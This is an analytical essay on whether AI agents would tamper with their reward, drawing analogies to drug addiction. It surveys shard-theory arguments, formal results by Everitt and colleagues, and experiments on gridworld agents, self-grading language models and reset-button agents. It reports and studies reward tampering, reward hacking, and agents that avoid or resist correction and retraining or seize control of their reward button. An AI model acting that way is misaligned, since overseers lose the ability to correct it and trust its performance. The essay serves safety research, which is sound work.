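Someone whose life is fairly good, with an s of 6, refuses the drug if γ is 0.99, because the left side is then about 5.2. If γ is 0.9, the left side is about 6.9, so they take it. This less patient person makes the same predictions, but values a month that is a year away only 28 per cent as much as the present month. After the first six months, they get 5 a month from the drug, less than the 6 they had before. They continue, as they expected to, because stopping would now give them only 4.

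A third person has an s of 3, perhaps because they are in constant pain. For them the drug is better at either discount factor, because even 5 a month is more than 3. This fits Hogarth's view that people take drugs to cope with misery, and the finding that dependence is more common among people with low incomes or psychiatric disorders. That finding has other possible explanations, such as that dependence can make people poor.

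All three people have perfect foresight, but two of them take the drug. Foresight leads a person to refuse the drug only if they dislike what they foresee.

The example also assumes that the person counts later enjoyment of the drug as a benefit, even though they don't want the drug yet. The foresight argument instead assumes that people judge the future by what they value now. Suppose the patient person with an s of 6 cares mainly about raising their children well. By that standard, a month of happily using the drug and neglecting the children may be worth nothing, however much their future self enjoys it. They would then refuse a drug even if it offered 9 a month forever. Shard theorists need people and AI agents to judge the future by their current values, as well as predict it.

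### The mathematician's pill

Suppose a mathematician has spent years trying to prove a theorem. Someone offers her a pill that will give her exactly the feeling she would have if she proved it. The pill is safe, legal and not addictive, and it won't make her believe that she has a proof. If her goal is to prove the theorem, she has no reason to take the pill, because it won't bring her any closer to a proof.

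The mathematician's refusal is different from most people's refusal of heroin. Someone offered heroin may expect it to feel wonderful but refuse because of what would happen later. If heroin were harmless, legal and not addictive, many people who now refuse it might try it. The mathematician's pill has none of these drawbacks, and she still doesn't want it as a substitute for a proof. She can refuse it without predicting any change in her values, because she only has to notice that it doesn't do what she wants.

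This makes the pill a better test than heroin of whether someone values reward. Suppose she could have the feeling or the proof, but not both. By Turner's definition, a reward optimizer would choose the feeling, at least if the feeling counts as reward, while someone who wanted the theorem proved would choose the proof. Refusing heroin is much weaker evidence of what someone values, because a reward optimizer could also refuse it if addiction would mean less reward in the long run.

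Real mathematicians probably care about both the proof and the feeling. A mathematician might refuse to swap the proof for the pill but happily take the pill when she doesn't have to give up the proof, just as people drink diet cola because they like sweetness and don't need the sugar. How much she would give up for the feeling shows how much she values it.

Foresight matters again if the pill can change what she wants. Suppose it acts on dopamine as a drug does, so that every dose makes her more likely to take another. After fifty doses, she may care more about the pill than about the theorem. If she can predict this, she has a reason to refuse even the Saturday pill. Otherwise, wanting the proof more than the feeling might not protect her, because she could start taking the pill for fun without deciding to give up mathematics.

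## Would an agent with foresight refuse to tamper with its reward?

The mathematician can refuse the pill because she knows what it would do to her and still cares about her theorem. Shard theorists expect a capable AI agent to leave its reward alone for the same reason. Researchers have proved versions of this claim for idealised agents that judge the future by their present values. It is less certain that training would produce such an agent, or that the agent would understand the danger before it tampered by accident and training reinforced the tampering. An agent that protects its values this way may also stop its developers from correcting those values.

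### Four premises and an inequality

The foresight argument needs four premises:

1. The agent cares about something in the world, such as clean floors.
2. It knows that training changes it, and roughly how.
3. It predicts that tampering would lead training to change its values.
4. It judges what happens after that change by the values it has now.

If all four hold, the agent has a reason not to tamper. But it may like reward too, so the reason also has to be strong enough. A simple inequality captures the trade-off, although Turner doesn't put it this way. The agent refuses when

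p × L > w × R

where p is the chance, by its own estimate, that tampering would change its values, L is how much worse the future would then be by its present values, R is the extra reward from tampering, and w is how much it values each unit of reward.

Suppose the trash robot expects to bin 10,000 more cans, but would bin none if it came to care about the supervisor's button instead. It thinks that pressing the button once has a 1 per cent chance of causing this change, so the expected loss is 100 cans. One press brings a reward of 1, so the robot refuses unless it values that reward more than 100 cans.

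Tampering is more attractive if the robot can choose its own reward. A robot that can write a million in the log refuses only if it values a unit of reward at less than a ten-thousandth of a can. So even a slight interest in reward could be enough to make it tamper, unless something limits the number or the robot cares less about each extra unit. Tampering is also more attractive if the robot doesn't look far ahead. A robot that cares only about the 50 cans left in today's shift expects to lose just half a can by tampering.

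Setting each term to zero shows what the argument depends on.

| Term set to zero | How this could happen | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| p | The robot's weights are frozen, or it doesn't realise that training changes it | The prediction of changed values is missing, so any interest in reward favours tampering |
| L | The robot cares only about reward, or about nothing after the change | The robot has no present values to protect, or doesn't apply them to the future |
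| w | The robot doesn't value reward | All four premises can hold, and any expected loss is enough for refusal |
| R | Tampering brings no reward, as with the switch that adds to the advantage | The same as when w is zero |

Turner's essay gives two reasons why the robot would leave the button alone. The first is that training has reinforced the robot's thoughts about trash and not about reward, so the button doesn't tempt it (w is close to zero). The second is the foresight argument, in which the robot sees that it would lose something by pressing the button (p and L are not zero). With only the first reason, the robot would have no motive to either press the button or avoid it.

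### Omohundro's chess robot

The argument is older than shard theory. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, claimed that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. (A utility function scores each outcome by how desirable the agent finds it.) His talk on the paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of an agent that loves books. If someone gave it the goal of burning them, it would act against what it now wants, so it has good reason to guard its goals.

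Omohundro thinks that whether such an agent would wirehead depends on exactly what its utility function refers to. A chess-playing robot will contain a memory register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can stop playing and increase the count directly, which Omohundro compares to an alcoholic taking a drink. Increasing the count achieves nothing if the robot's goal is to win real games. Both robots would protect their goals, but tampering satisfies the first robot's goal.

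Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might welcome a change to its utility function if the function refers to itself, or if storing it takes a lot of memory. It might also add a desire for revenge and reveal it to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) thinks the agent's choice depends on whether it judges an action by the utility function it has beforehand or the one it will have afterwards. An agent that uses the later function can rewrite it to give every outcome the highest possible score, while one that uses the earlier function can see that the rewrite would make it stop working for what it now wants. Tomasik counts drugs as a way of faking reward. He gives a similar explanation for why people would refuse a machine that made them believe everyone was happy, which is that they want their families to actually be well. He calls the argument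 speculative and says he has heard of real AI systems that did wirehead.

### What the proofs cover

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In one of their models, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. If uₖ is the agent's utility function at step k and hₖ is everything that has happened up to then, one kind of agent, which they call hedonistic, values a plan at

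u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

so that its later utility functions judge each moment. What they call a realistic agent uses its present function throughout:

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

It also predicts that its future self will act on whatever utility function it has by then. An "ignorant" agent uses the same sum but plans as if its present policy will make all its future choices.

Suppose the trash robot bins a can in 60 per cent of time steps, each can has a utility of 1, and γ is 0.99. The robot could edit itself so that everything has a utility of 1, and it would then stand still. It can make the edit without interrupting what it is doing in the current step.

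| Agent | Value of making the edit | Value of not making it | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 60 | It doesn't judge the future by its present values |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | It doesn't predict the effect of the change |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 60 | None |

The hedonistic robot makes the edit. The ignorant robot is indifferent, so it might make the edit by accident and then stop binning trash. The realistic robot refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, then on the path it actually follows, it will never choose a modification that makes its later choices worse by its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as ones that help it compute faster.

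Bill Hibbard had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would not choose to modify its utility function. But his agents modified themselves only if this strictly increased the value of their plans. Everitt and colleagues point out that this condition would stop even an ignorant agent from modifying itself, because such an agent never expects to gain from an edit. Their own theorem lets the agent break ties in any way, so the result depends on the agent's foresight.

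The theorem doesn't cover most reward tampering, however. A chess agent whose utility is the reward it receives won't use a command that rewrites its utility function, since its future self would then have no reason to win games. But the theorem allows the agent to alter the chess program so that it reports a win. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such tampering to a companion paper. The trash robot tampers in the same way when it edits the log. The theorem implies that a robot whose utility is the number in the log will go on wanting a high number, which gives it no reason to leave the log alone.

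In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider agents whose reward function can change. An ordinary reward maximizer expects its future reward to come from whatever function it has by then, so it may benefit from installing one that gives more reward. The alternative, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is an agent that scores every future it imagines with its current reward function. If it also predicts how a new function would change its later choices, its only reason to influence the function is to preserve it.

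This result requires three assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's choices. It must not reveal anything about how the world works. And rewards must depend on the state of the world, not on the reward function itself. Omohundro's exceptions violate these assumptions. For example, an agent that changes its goals to frighten a rival violates the first, because the goals themselves affect the rival, and a utility function that refers to itself violates the third.

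A designer can use these results to build an agent that won't want a different reward function. Turner makes the harder claim that ordinary training would produce a similar agent without anyone designing it to judge the future this way.

### Cocaine in the crib

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, training reinforces the robot's trash-related thoughts until they steer it towards clean floors in many situations. The robot also learns, correctly, that pressing the button would reinforce the decision to press it. It can predict that a future self that cared about the button would leave trash lying around, so it decides not to press the button. Turner thinks the same reasoning works for almost any value an agent might have, because almost any value is served less well if the agent stops acting on it.

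Turner draws a similar conclusion from his passage on cocaine and value iteration. Real agents won't try every action, because some would kill them, so he infers that their algorithms won't force them to explore wireheading either.

Deadly actions and tampering, however, have opposite effects on training. A robot that drives down the stairs gets no more reward in that attempt, so training makes the actions that led to the fall less likely, but a robot that edits its log gets more reward than usual, so training makes the edit more likely. A robot could therefore become very cautious about stairs without learning any caution about its log. That caution has to come from something else, which in Turner's account is foresight.

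A robot might also hit the button early in training, before it has any foresight. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict the effects of pressing it, and he adds in a footnote that parents should keep cocaine out of the crib until their children can understand addiction. This is sensible, but it means that the foresight argument doesn't apply until the agent has foresight, and developers have to prevent tampering before then.

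A language model may develop foresight sooner than a robot that starts from nothing. Its pretraining text describes reinforcement learning, so it could predict from the first attempt that training will change it. Predicting what one particular edit would do to its values is harder, and even people who have read a great deal about addiction can be wrong about what a drug will do to them.

### Learning from one bad evening

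An agent might also learn to refuse without much foresight. In the ketamine example from the forum contributor Grietzer (peligrietzer), a maths student takes the drug one evening, which reinforces his decision to take it, but from the same evening he also learns that it ruins his studying.

Reinforcement works gradually, so after one evening the student has only a weak tendency to take ketamine again. But one evening can be enough to teach him the fact about studying. He can act on that fact straight away because he already wants to do maths, and this established desire easily overrides the new tendency. Grietzer concludes that an agent could explore fairly freely without losing its values, and wouldn't need complicated reflection to protect them.

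The ketamine example depends on the harm being obvious, since the drug spoils the student's maths on the same evening he takes it. A robot that edits its log once may bin trash just as well for the rest of the day, so it would see no immediate conflict with what it cares about. The danger is that it will edit the log more often in future, which it can't observe in one trial. Smoking is a closer comparison than ketamine, because a first cigarette does little visible damage to anything the smoker values.

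Grietzer proposed an experiment to test the idea. The experimenter first trains an agent in a game that rewards it for jumping high, then adds potions that change how high it can jump, so that the agent learns their effects. Finally, the experimenter adds a green potion that makes the agent jump less high but multiplies its reward by enough that it still gets more reward than before. Grietzer tentatively predicted that the agent would try green potions and then avoid them, because it would already have a shard against anything that weakens its jumps.

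Suppose a normal jump earns a reward of 10, and the potion lowers the jump's value to 6 but triples the reward. The agent then earns 18, so drinking has an advantage of 8 at first. Each sip will make a policy-gradient learner more likely to drink again, and if it keeps sipping occasionally, it should end up drinking regularly. Grietzer's prediction requires the agent to learn what the potion does to its jumps, and to stop sipping, before reinforcement makes drinking a habit. He recognised that the outcome might depend on which happens first.

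Grietzer also suggested a red potion that improves jumping but lowers the reward. Training should eventually stop the agent from drinking it, and he wondered whether this would push the agent to form some idea of reward to make sense of what was happening. An agent that had learned about red potions first might respond to green ones more like a reward maximizer. Grietzer told a reader that he hadn't run the experiment but hoped to try something like it.

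### Could training make reward more tempting?

The foresight argument assumes that w, the agent's interest in reward, is fixed. But training would probably increase w if Christiano is right, in his objection to *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a policy aiming at reward will tend to outscore one aiming at the task.

Byrnes replied that an agent can settle on a goal before it has explored enough for training to separate reward from the task. The robot first gets reward by binning trash, so it might come to want the reward, the binned trash, or both. If it mainly wants binned trash and by then understands its own situation, its later choices affect which experiences it has, and therefore what training can reinforce. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, agreed that agents might learn goals other than reward before training converges.

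Lukas Finnveden distinguished two cases, which I think is the most useful part of the exchange. In the first, reward matches the task almost perfectly unless the agent seizes control of the reward process. Byrnes could be right about this case, because an agent that refuses to take that one drastic step never has the experience that would change it. In the second, reward always differs slightly from the task. For example, a model that learns from human ratings can nearly always score a little better by working out what the rater will like, and it can do this without ever facing a decision that looks like taking heroin. Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as pressure towards simpler policies, might still favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

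Finnveden's second case seems closer to how developers train language models with human ratings. Foresight would help there only if the agent recognised thousands of small, ordinary improvements as a threat to its values. By the time it could tamper, w might have risen enough to reverse the inequality.

Jacob Cannell objected to the combination of abilities that Turner assumes. He argued that an agent that can predict how future updates will change it must be model-based, so it can also predict future reward and will pursue it. Turner had described an agent that avoids a high-reward blueberry because eating it would change its values. Cannell bet that EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model, would go for the blueberry. He accepted that people avoid drugs in roughly the way Turner described, but attributed this to long-term planning that aims more at gaining power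 over their circumstances than at pleasure.

Cannell is probably right about EfficientZero, which ranks its plans by predicted reward. But an agent can predict reward without ranking its plans by it. A person can predict that heroin would feel wonderful and still prefer a life without it. Similarly, a model-based agent could predict that the log would show 10 but rank its plans by how clean the floors would be. Turner answered that people noticed long ago that indulging a vice strengthens it, without knowing anything about reward circuits, so even a crude model of how one's values drift can be useful. He wasn't sure, quantitatively, when an agent's concern about drift would outweigh its interest in reward.

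Wei Dai described how an agent might become interested in reward. Suppose the agent receives its reward as an input. If training has made it curious, it will notice that the reward depends on its behaviour. It may then consider whether it should try to increase the reward. Even if it decides that it shouldn't, a small change to its weights would reverse that decision and increase its expected reward, so training should push it towards that change. Dai added that nobody could come up with such an account without first considering that agents might want reward, which Turner's essay had discouraged people from doing. Turner agreed with this last point and softened the essay's wording, but he doubted that training would push an agent towards caring about reward in the way Dai described.

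Pope objected that if the agent never answers yes, that answer never earns more reward, so the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Gray thought the mathematics did contain a push toward answering yes. Both have a point, since the formula describes an average over everything the agent might do. If the agent tampers with probability 0.00001 and gains 9 each time, the average push on the weight for tampering is about 0.00009 per attempt. In an actual run, the push is about 9 in roughly one attempt out of 100,000 and zero in the rest. Over enough attempts, the run's average matches the formula's, but a run that ends before the agent first tampers contains no push at all.

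Oliver Sourbut noted that training can make an untried action more likely by reinforcing similar ones, so a robot that had learned to fool its camera might become more likely to edit its log. An agent can also think about reward without tampering. If such thoughts help it predict what the supervisor wants, and so do ordinary tasks better, training will reinforce them long before the agent finds a way to tamper. Turner replied that the agent may have already learned simpler habits that work just as well without these thoughts. For example, a robot that already grabs every can it sees gains nothing from thinking about how cans lead to reward.

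### Will warnings be enough?

Gray was alarmed that heroin addiction happens at all. Many people avoid heroin because they have heard others condemn it, and he didn't think this strategy would scale to a superintelligence.

Turner wasn't convinced. He suggested that developers could tell an AI early in training that pressing the reward button would change its values, and explain how. He thought this would be good advice for an agent with almost any values, so the agent would have its own reasons to follow it. He added that the advice wouldn't make the agent's values good in the first place.

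In the inequality, a warning raises the agent's estimate of p. This can change the decision of an agent that has values to protect and had assumed that pressing was harmless, but it doesn't affect an agent whose L is zero. A very capable agent may also discover ways to influence its training that its developers never thought of, and a list of forbidden buttons wouldn't cover them. An explanation of how reinforcement works, which Turner's imagined warning includes, should transfer better to new cases. But an agent that already wants reward could use the same explanation to find ways to tamper.

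### Ten accidents in a million attempts

Even an agent with every reason to refuse may tamper by accident, because training makes agents try unlikely actions. Suppose the robot has one opportunity to edit its log in each attempt, and takes it with a probability of 1 in 100,000. This could happen if the training program replaces one action in a hundred with a random choice from a thousand possible actions, one of which is the edit. In a million attempts, the robot will edit the log about ten times, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 22,000. The training program reinforces the edit every time, whether the robot chose it or made it at random.

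How much ten accidents matter depends on the size of each update. With a fake reward of 10 and a baseline of 1, the advantage of an edit is 9. If the learning rate is 0.1, each edit adds about 0.9 to the weight for editing, which multiplies the odds of another edit by about 2.5. The next accident therefore comes sooner, and the one after that sooner still. Editing becomes common after about a dozen cases, which would take around 170,000 attempts on average. With a learning rate of 0.001, ten edits raise the odds by only 9 per cent, and it would take about 11 million attempts for editing to take over. (These figures assume that nothing else in training pushes against the edit, and that the robot can edit directly without first learning how.)

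People face far fewer choices of this kind than an agent in training. Suppose each adult gets twenty chances to try heroin and is equally likely to accept each time. If 2.4 per cent of adults try it, they accept about one offer in 800. An agent that refused as reliably would tamper about 1,200 times in a million opportunities, even before reinforcement made tampering more likely. To have a 99 per cent chance of never tampering in a million opportunities, its probability of tampering each time would have to be below about 1 in 100 million. So the fact that most people avoid heroin is weak evidence that an agent would get through training without tampering, even if foresight is what stops them.

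A commenter told a story, which Turner endorsed, about how an agent might avoid this. The agent gets reward for human approval and learns early on to be honest. Later it realises that tricking people would also bring approval. It decides to avoid situations where it might trick people by accident, because the reward would reinforce the trickery. If the robot likewise stays far enough from the computer with the log that editing the log would take two random actions in a row, the probability of an accidental edit falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, and the expected number of accidents in a million attempts is 0.0001. But the robot must have enough foresight to keep its distance before the accidents begin, and its ordinary work mustn't require it to use that computer. An AI that writes software and runs its own tests can't stay far from the files that determine its score.

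Daniel Filan, who helped write the 2016 proofs, also doubted the story, because he expected training in a complicated environment to reward agents for trying new things in case they turn out to be good. An agent with this habit would explore on purpose and might gradually take up subtle manipulation, as someone who reads a lot about social tricks may become a bit manipulative without meaning to.

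Turner expected the habit to become more selective with experience. Bad changes to an agent's values would have unpleasant results, so it could learn to try new things only when they don't obviously threaten what it cares about. He said that he was curious about maths and art, for example, but not about a life of crime. He was less confident that the same would be true of AI. One difficulty is that people usually suffer when an experiment goes badly, whereas a robot that edits its log gets a higher reward, which counts as success in training.

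The mathematical results don't settle this, because they describe agents that know what each modification will do and choose whether to make it. Random actions aren't chosen that way. Everitt and colleagues mention that exploration usually lowers an agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent that can modify itself might switch its exploration off. This would protect it from accidents but also stop it from learning things its developers want it to learn.

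### Guarding the button

An agent can refuse to press its reward button and still want to control it. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Pope says the trash robot would probably try to take control of the button to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values in ways it didn't approve of. He calls this seeking power rather than reward, but the supervisor would lose control of the button in either case.

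In Everitt and colleagues' grid world of rocks and diamonds, the designer wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks. A user on the grid will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees how changing that function would change its behaviour, stays away from the switches that alter its reward. For the same reason, it stays away from the user, so the mistake goes uncorrected and the agent keeps collecting rocks.

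Everitt and colleagues describe another agent that also uses its current reward function, but plans as if later corrections will not affect its choices. It has no reason to use the switches or avoid the user, so it passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. This agent does what the designer wants because it ignores an effect that the foresight argument requires an agent to consider. However, it also won't protect its reward function from accidental damage, so the better design depends on whether the designer is more worried about accidents or about resistance to correction.

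A third design avoids choosing between these. The agent treats what people tell it as evidence about what they want, and tries to bring that about. In the grid world, it goes to the user as soon as it can because it expects to learn something. But it might question people more forcefully than they would like, and if it misunderstands how feedback relates to what they want, it could ignore a correction it should accept.

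Nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce an agent that accepts correction and still protects itself from tampering. The inequality applies equally to correction and tampering. Suppose the supervisor decides to retrain the trash robot to sort glass for recycling. The robot is almost certain that this would change its values, so p is close to 1, and by its present values it would lose most of the 10,000 cans it expected to bin. It therefore has a much stronger reason to resist the supervisor than it had to avoid pressing the button once. Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates to the reward function as a form of reward tampering, so the same foresight that keeps the robot from pressing the button could give it a reason to tamper.

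## What have artificial agents done when they could tamper with their reward?

Very different kinds of agents learn to tamper when tampering earns more reward than the task. Any learner that finds an easier source of reward would do the same, so this alone doesn't make them like addicts. Addicts keep taking a drug even when it does them serious harm, and they give up things they used to care about. There is much less evidence that artificial agents do this. In one set of experiments, a reset button stopped agents from learning a task that would have earned them more reward, but a small penalty for each press was enough for them to learn it. None of these experiments shows an agent refusing to tamper because it foresaw a change in its values. One study also suggests that training can make a language model more inclined to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, which would make foresight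 a weaker protection against tampering.

### When tampering pays better than the task

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes one of the early experiments, in a set of small games played on a grid. In this game, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at each step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent steps onto a particular square, a bucket covers its head and it sees every plant as watered. This is what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering.

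Leike and colleagues trained agents for a million steps with two algorithms: A2C, a policy-gradient method, and Rainbow, which learns a value estimate for each action. As training went on, both kinds of agent learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. Using the bucket had no downside for the agents, so we can't tell whether they would have kept using it if it had.

The result also doesn't show that they wanted reward. As Leike and colleagues point out, the agent has no way of knowing that the bucket isn't a device for watering all the plants at once. An agent might therefore go to the bucket because it wanted watered plants or because it wanted reward. An agent that wanted neither could have wandered there by accident and had the move reinforced, like the trash robot that knocked the supervisor's button with its arm.

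Africa and Ting gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a similar opportunity. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward was the answer's true score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but its reward was still the true score. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

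When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The gap between grade and accuracy was largest for summaries, at about 0.92, and much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so tampering doesn't always stop a model from doing the task.

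However, models in the honest condition, which gained nothing from high grades, still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so control of the reward can explain only about 0.37 of the 0.92. The accuracy measure may also exaggerate the models' overconfidence, because it counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary and so gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words.

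This experiment provides little evidence about addiction. A person who takes heroin could still find work and friends rewarding. But when a model's grade is its entire reward, a correct answer adds no reward beyond the grade, so the model loses nothing by neglecting the task. Africa and Ting didn't penalize high grades or return to true scores afterwards to see how long the inflation would last. The advantage of a perfect grade would also fade over time, as it did when the trash robot edited its log.

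The experiment doesn't test foresight either. The models saw the same self-grading prompt in the honest and selfgrade conditions, so they couldn't have learned from the prompt that their grade had become their reward. They could learn to inflate their grades simply because training reinforced high ones. This fits the shard theorists' view that reinforcement can strengthen an action without the learner thinking about reward.

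Tampering may also spread from one setting to another. According to Metoyer, Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained on tasks they could game can generalise to tampering with their own reward. If so, keeping one particular button out of an agent's reach would protect developers less than it seems to.

### When the task would pay more

Addiction is puzzling because many addicts would be better off without the drug. An experiment that imitates this has to give the agent less reward for tampering than for doing the task, and then test whether the agent tampers anyway.

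Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir tried something like this with the video game Snake in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018). The player steers a snake around a board, here 8 by 8 squares. Each seed the snake eats earns a reward and makes it one square longer, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. Behzadan and colleagues added a "drug" that earned k times the reward of a seed but made the snake u squares longer, which made the rest of the game harder.

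They derived a condition under which a snake should become addicted:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

where n is the width of the board and L₀ is the snake's starting length. They also required k to be smaller than u. With n at 8 and L₀ at 4, the right-hand side is 60. According to the paper, one experiment met both requirements, with k at 6, u at 8 and γ at 0.9. But the left-hand side is then 5/0.9, or about 5.6. To exceed 60, k would have to be above 55 and u at least 56, so a single dose would nearly fill the board.

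The condition is sufficient for addiction but not necessary. It is also stricter than it needs to be, because it ignores discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a snake that ate a seed at every step would have a future worth only ten seeds. This suggests replacing 60 with 10, but 5.6 is still too small to meet the condition.

The snakes ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant. The same was true in another experiment with k at 1.5 and u at 4. In both experiments, they scored lower than snakes in a version where the drug did nothing. The drug's temptation might explain the lower scores, but so might the snakes' length, because longer snakes crash more easily. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the snakes may have got stuck with a mediocre policy that more exploration would have improved.

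Even if the snakes had clearly preferred the drug, they would not have been much like addicts. Behzadan and colleagues define addiction as choosing the drug when its immediate reward outweighs the worse future it leads to. A snake that does this is making the best choice by its own discounted reward, like the impatient person in the economists' theory of rational addiction. The paper describes Redish's surge of dopamine, which learning can't cancel, but in its equations the drug is just a larger reward, which the snake can learn to expect. The snake also can't alter its reward process, and the drug doesn't change its values, so the experiment bears on neither addiction nor the foresight argument.

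Metoyer's experiments come closer, because they include real tampering and calculate what the agents lost by it. The agents' simulated needs build up over time, and some of the agents could reset all their needs at once. In the main game, an agent has at most 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it chooses one of seven actions, and Metoyer turned one that normally does nothing into the reset button.

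Agents learned to solve the game in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In another game, where the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a ball, all 20 runs without the button succeeded and all 20 with it failed. The table shows the four versions of the main game. In two of them, the training program put the advantages in each batch on a common scale, which Metoyer calls normalization.

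| Growth of each need per step | Normalization | Runs solved without the button | Runs solved with the button | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9% |

Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the game and found that on every one, an agent could get a reward of at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and also reaching the goal. An agent that never reached the goal could get at most 0.75, and the trained agents got about 0.7. They neglected the task even though completing it would have roughly doubled their reward.

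The button-pressing is weaker evidence of addiction than it first appears, because an agent choosing at random would press the button on one step in seven, or about 14 per cent. The trained agents pressed it less often than this when their needs grew slowly and more often when their needs grew fast. The rest of their behaviour was nearly random too. Metoyer measured the entropy of their policies, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to take any action. The four versions had typical values between 1.84 and 1.94, and the maximum is 1.95.

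The agents pressed less as training went on. With normalization on and slowly growing needs, the share of steps spent pressing fell from about 25 per cent after 200,000 steps of training to 6 per cent by the end. With faster-growing needs, it fell from 71 to 27 per cent. In Redish's model, by contrast, every dose adds to the drug's value.

Most of these agents had also never learned the task, so they had no skill to lose. All but one of the 80 reached the goal at least once, but usually by chance. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had partly learned to reach it before their performance declined. People with severe addictions, by contrast, often lose interest in work and relationships they already had.

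In seven runs, Metoyer could time both a rise in pressing and a fall in success, and the rise came first in all seven. We would expect this order if pressing displaced the task, but it happened in fewer than a tenth of the runs.

Metoyer has a possible explanation for the agents' failure but hasn't tested it. Even an agent that acts at random presses the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it already gets most of the reward that relieving them can provide. It seldom reaches the goal, and the reward for doing so may have little influence among the frequent small rewards for pressing. If this is right, the agents failed because the button made it hard to learn anything better, and a strong desire to press it isn't needed to explain the failure.

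### Paying for each press

Metoyer also trained agents that lost some reward every time they pressed the button. The table gives the results when needs grew slowly and normalization was on, with 20 runs for each penalty size.

| Price of each press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Runs averaging at least one press per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 19 |
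| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, every run succeeded, though the agents learned more slowly than agents without a button. The penalty is small compared with the 0.75 that an agent gets for its first press. Metoyer had predicted that most agents would keep pressing and that only three of the 20 runs would succeed.

The agents did keep pressing when the penalty was lower, which is the closest they came to persistent tampering despite a penalty. In a simplified version of the game with a penalty of 0.01 per press, the best policy is to press once and then go to the goal. The trained agents typically pressed about 27 times per attempt, for a total penalty of about 0.27, and most never learned the game.

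The agents that were penalized for pressing the button faced the penalty from the start of training, so the results show that a penalty can prevent habitual pressing, not that it can stop agents that already press habitually. A closer comparison with addiction would train agents without a penalty and introduce one later. Researchers do something similar with rats, letting them learn to take cocaine before adding an electric shock.

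Some of Metoyer's agents without a reset button behaved more like addicts than those with one. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved one of their needs. With normalization on, they did this in none of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but in 18 of 20 when needs grew by 1/30. When needs grew by 1/20, agents that kept doing this lost between 1.27 and 1.54 of reward per attempt, not counting any reward for the task, because their other two needs went unmet.

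Metoyer suspected that the agents had settled into this routine before they found the goal. To test this, early in training Metoyer started some agents in the room with the goal. Ten of those 20 runs still ended in the routine, compared with nine of 20 without this help. In the other game, agents also picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but nearly all had stopped by the end.

Dropping and regrabbing a key is reward hacking rather than tampering, since it leaves the reward process unchanged. It is still relevant to the comparison with addiction, because the agents persisted at a loss and neglected the task even though their learning signal was ordinary throughout and nothing acted like a drug. So compulsive tampering alone wouldn't show that tampering had affected an agent's learning in the way Redish thinks drugs affect learning in the brain.

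Adding a reward to help an agent learn can also make it perform worse if the agent can reset that reward. In one version of the main game, agents rewarded only for solving it succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. With needs added, agents succeeded in all 20 runs when they had no reset button, but in only 1 when they had one.

These results come from a single-author preprint and cover two simple games and one learning algorithm. Metoyer used almost the same settings throughout, and different settings might have produced less random behaviour. To Metoyer's credit, the paper reports that 9 of its 23 hypotheses failed.

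### Would an agent turn down whisky?

Another of Leike and colleagues' games comes closer to testing foresight. An agent crosses a grid to reach gold worth 50 points, and loses 1 point for every step. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 points. After drinking, it moves at random nine times out of ten, so it usually takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

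Whether agents drank depended on how they learned. Rainbow normally uses a form of Q-learning, which learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow action a in situation s. After each step it moves this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation. The formula therefore assumes that the agent will take the best of these actions. Leike and colleagues also tried Rainbow with a different rule, called Sarsa, which uses the action that the agent really takes next:

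r + γ Q(s′, a′)

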